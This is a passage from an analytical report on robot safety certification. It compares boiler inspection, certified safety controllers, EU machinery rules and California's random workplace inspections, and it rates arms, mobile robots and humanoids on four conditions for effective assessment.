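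Boiler explosions became rare in the twentieth century, but not only because of the code and the inspectors. Electric motors replaced steam engines in many factories, and steel and welding improved. States also adopted their boiler laws at very different times, with the National Board's magazine reporting on South Carolina's new law as late as 2005. Comparing each state's explosions per boiler before and after its law would be better evidence than the national decline.

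### Programmable safety controllers

The closest precedent for robot control software is the programmable safety controller. Until the 1990s, most factories stopped dangerous machines with relays, which are electrically operated switches. Pressing the emergency stop opened a relay and cut the power. The logic was in the wiring, so an inspector could follow it on a diagram, but changing it meant rewiring the machine.

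Ordinary programmable controllers had been running production lines since around 1970, but engineers did not trust them with emergency stops. A software error or a faulty chip could leave an output switched on, and pressing the stop button would then do nothing. As late as 1997, the international standard for electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, required hard-wired electromechanical parts for emergency stops that cut the power immediately.

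German standards bodies published criteria for computers in safety systems around 1990, and the TÜV testing organisations certified controllers against them. A typical certified controller has two processors that run the same program and compare results, and it switches its outputs off if the results disagree. It also tests its own memory and outputs. IEC 61508, published between 1998 and 2000, provided an international basis for such assessments. The American standard for industrial machinery accepted suitably certified controllers for emergency stops in 2002, and the 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1 dropped its requirement for hard-wired parts.

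The order of these events suggests that common criteria and outside approval helped software replace relays. Manufacturers also had commercial reasons to switch. Microprocessors became cheap, large machines needed less wiring, and a programmable controller could show a technician which of forty gates was open. Certification probably removed an obstacle to a change that factories already wanted.

The controller's maker pays the assessor and spreads the cost over thousands of identical units. The assessor examines the hardware, the built-in software and the programming tool, but not the program that a factory later writes for its own machine. The factory's engineers usually assemble that program from certified blocks, such as those for an emergency stop and a two-handed start button. They then have to test the finished machine themselves.

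Robot makers could use the same division, certifying the platform and testing the application separately. But many mistakes happen in the application. In *Out of Control* (1995), the UK's Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 incidents involving control systems of various kinds. It traced 44% of them mainly to an inadequate specification, 21% to changes after the system entered service, and only 15% to errors in design and implementation. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that even a perfect controller would have carried out many wrong instructions.

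No accident statistics distinguish machines with certified programmable controllers from machines with relays, so this precedent is much better evidence about acceptance than about injuries. It also depended on two features that learned components lack. Engineers could specify exactly what the controller had to do, and they could usually make it fail safely by switching everything off. A scanner-controlled stop on a wheeled robot has both features, but a neural network that recognises people does not, nor does a humanoid's balance control.

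### Presses and saws in Europe

European law has treated power presses, circular saws and similar machines as especially dangerous since the first Machinery Directive of 1989. Makers that did not fully follow harmonised standards had to pay a notified body for a type examination. Those that did could instead send their technical file to a notified body, which only acknowledged receipt and stored it.

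The directive of 2006, which applied from the end of 2009, removed even this step. A maker that fully applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements could now check its own press without involving a notified body. Such makers had not needed a full examination before either, so the relaxation was limited. The directive also extended the list of dangerous products to logic units for safety functions in general, such as programmable safety controllers.

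The European Commission wanted to reverse course in 2021. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* would have required outside certification for all high-risk machines, even if their makers applied harmonised standards. The case for this was weak, because the Commission's public consultation had produced mixed answers on whether makers' internal checks caused safety concerns. Member states amended the list of high-risk machines and its rules on self-assessment in their negotiating position, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States decide on their position on machinery and equipment regulation*. The final law kept self-declaration for most categories on the list if suitable standards exist.

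Europe lacked the good accident data that might have settled the argument. The new Machinery Regulation required member states to send accident data to the Commission by 20 July 2025, and every five years after that, so that the Commission could revise the list (European Commission, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2025). In November 2025, nine member states had still not sent theirs (CECE, *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*, 2025).

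The data that did arrive were hard to compare. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (draft minutes, April 2026) describes inconsistent national data, limited detail and different methods of reporting. Most of the data covered accidents at work. The Commission tried to add a European injury database that includes accidents elsewhere, but its structure was incompatible. The limited data on accidents outside work leave a serious gap for saws that people use at home, and the gap would be even bigger for home robots.

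Members of the expert group also wanted to know whether the machine had been at fault in each accident. A worker may lose a finger because a press had a bad guard, because the employer removed a good one, or because nobody maintained the brake. Type examination is meant to catch only the first of these failures. According to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), participants noted that EU-level data are limited in how well they distinguish faults in design or assessment from misuse.

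To judge whether type examination prevents injuries, researchers would also need to know how many presses of each type are in use and which procedure their makers followed. Without that information, a fall in press accidents could be due to factories scrapping old presses or moving the work abroad. As a result, there is little evidence of how compulsory assessment affects safety, even after more than thirty years.

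### Random inspections in California

The best causal evidence on safety inspection comes from workplaces. California's safety regulator inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

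Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced employment or sales, or made companies more likely to close. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own records, which is sensible because an inspection may make an employer keep better records.

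The boiler evidence is hard to interpret because careful owners in Victorian Manchester chose inspection, and their boilers might have exploded less often anyway. In California, inspectors selected employers at random, so an employer could not volunteer for a random inspection or avoid one by being careful. The fall in injuries is therefore unlikely to come from differences between inspected and uninspected employers.

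But the study measured the effect of inspecting workplaces, so we cannot infer from its 9.4% reduction how much product certification would achieve. The inspectors looked at how an employer used its machines, including guards, training and protective equipment, and could impose fines. Such an inspector might notice that someone has covered a robot's scanner. A product assessor examines a design, usually before sale, and may never see the warehouse where the robot will work, but might discover that the scanner misses dark trousers.

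The California inspectors also worked for the state and did not depend on the employers for their next job, like the steamboat inspectors of 1852 but unlike those of 1838. The study is a good argument for having independent inspectors visit places where robots work, but it only indirectly supports certificates that manufacturers buy.

### Which conditions hold for robots

Boiler inspection and safety controllers had several advantages that robots may lack. The table rates them, by judgement, on four conditions: a design that stays the same long enough to assess, failures that people can count, a payer who bears the losses, and tests that competent assessors agree on.

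| Condition | Steam boilers | Safety controllers | Robot arms | Mobile robots | Humanoids run by learned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Countable failures | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Only some |
| Payer who bears losses | Yes, if well insured | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Agreed tests | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |

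An industrial arm in a fenced cell is closest to the precedents. Its safety functions may stay the same for years, although a new gripper can change the risk. A wheeled warehouse robot has a fairly stable base, brakes and scanners, but its maker may retrain its camera network every month. Makers of humanoids are still changing both the body and the software.

Boiler explosions were easy to notice, and engineers could often find the cause afterwards. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* sorted 1,046 of them by cause, attributing 119 to collapsed internal tubes, 114 to low water or poor contact between water and plates, and 9 to external causes such as lightning. A robot arm's late stops are just as easy to count. A mobile robot's scanners can reveal many, but not all, of its camera network's misses. Engineers can count a humanoid's falls, but they cannot easily count its bad decisions,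 such as handing a child something dangerous, because most of these do no harm and nobody reports them.

Even countable accidents may be too rare to show whether certification works. Suppose a researcher compares certified robots with an equally large group of uncertified ones, and certification reduces accidents by a share r. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level of significance, the uncertified group needs about

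7.84 × (2 − r) / r²

accidents, if they happen independently. A reduction of 9.4%, as in California, would take about 1,700 accidents. One of 63%, as on the steamboats, would take only about 27. The fleet of 200 warehouse robots in the earlier example expects 0.29 dangerous failures a year in its scanner-controlled stop, so it would take 93 years to have 27. Near misses and staged tests have to provide most of the evidence, as they already do for safety controllers.

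The condition that robots most clearly lack is an assessor paid by the party that bears the losses. Workers' compensation insurers pay for many injuries from robot arms and mobile robots, but they seldom choose the assessor. Certified safety controllers became normal without this arrangement, so it is not essential for acceptance. It may matter more for robots, though, because their assessors have to make judgements that a second laboratory cannot easily repeat.

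Agreed tests exist for the conventional parts of all three kinds of robot, and standards bodies continue to maintain them. Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, notes in its *TC 128 Annual Report 2025* (2025) that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 became a harmonised standard in 2024. Tests for learned safety functions are much less developed. In April 2025, a representative of the European standards bodies told the Commission's expert group that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He thought few machines used AI-based safety systems, which could explain the lack of interest.

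A year later, the Commission was checking about 670 existing standards for gaps, including on AI. CECE reports that standards with gaps will remain usable with restrictions, so makers of arms and mobile robots can still use the agreed tests for brakes, guards and scanners. This does not provide an agreed test for a humanoid whose learned software has to determine whether stopping, stepping aside or lowering itself to the floor is safest for the person next to it.
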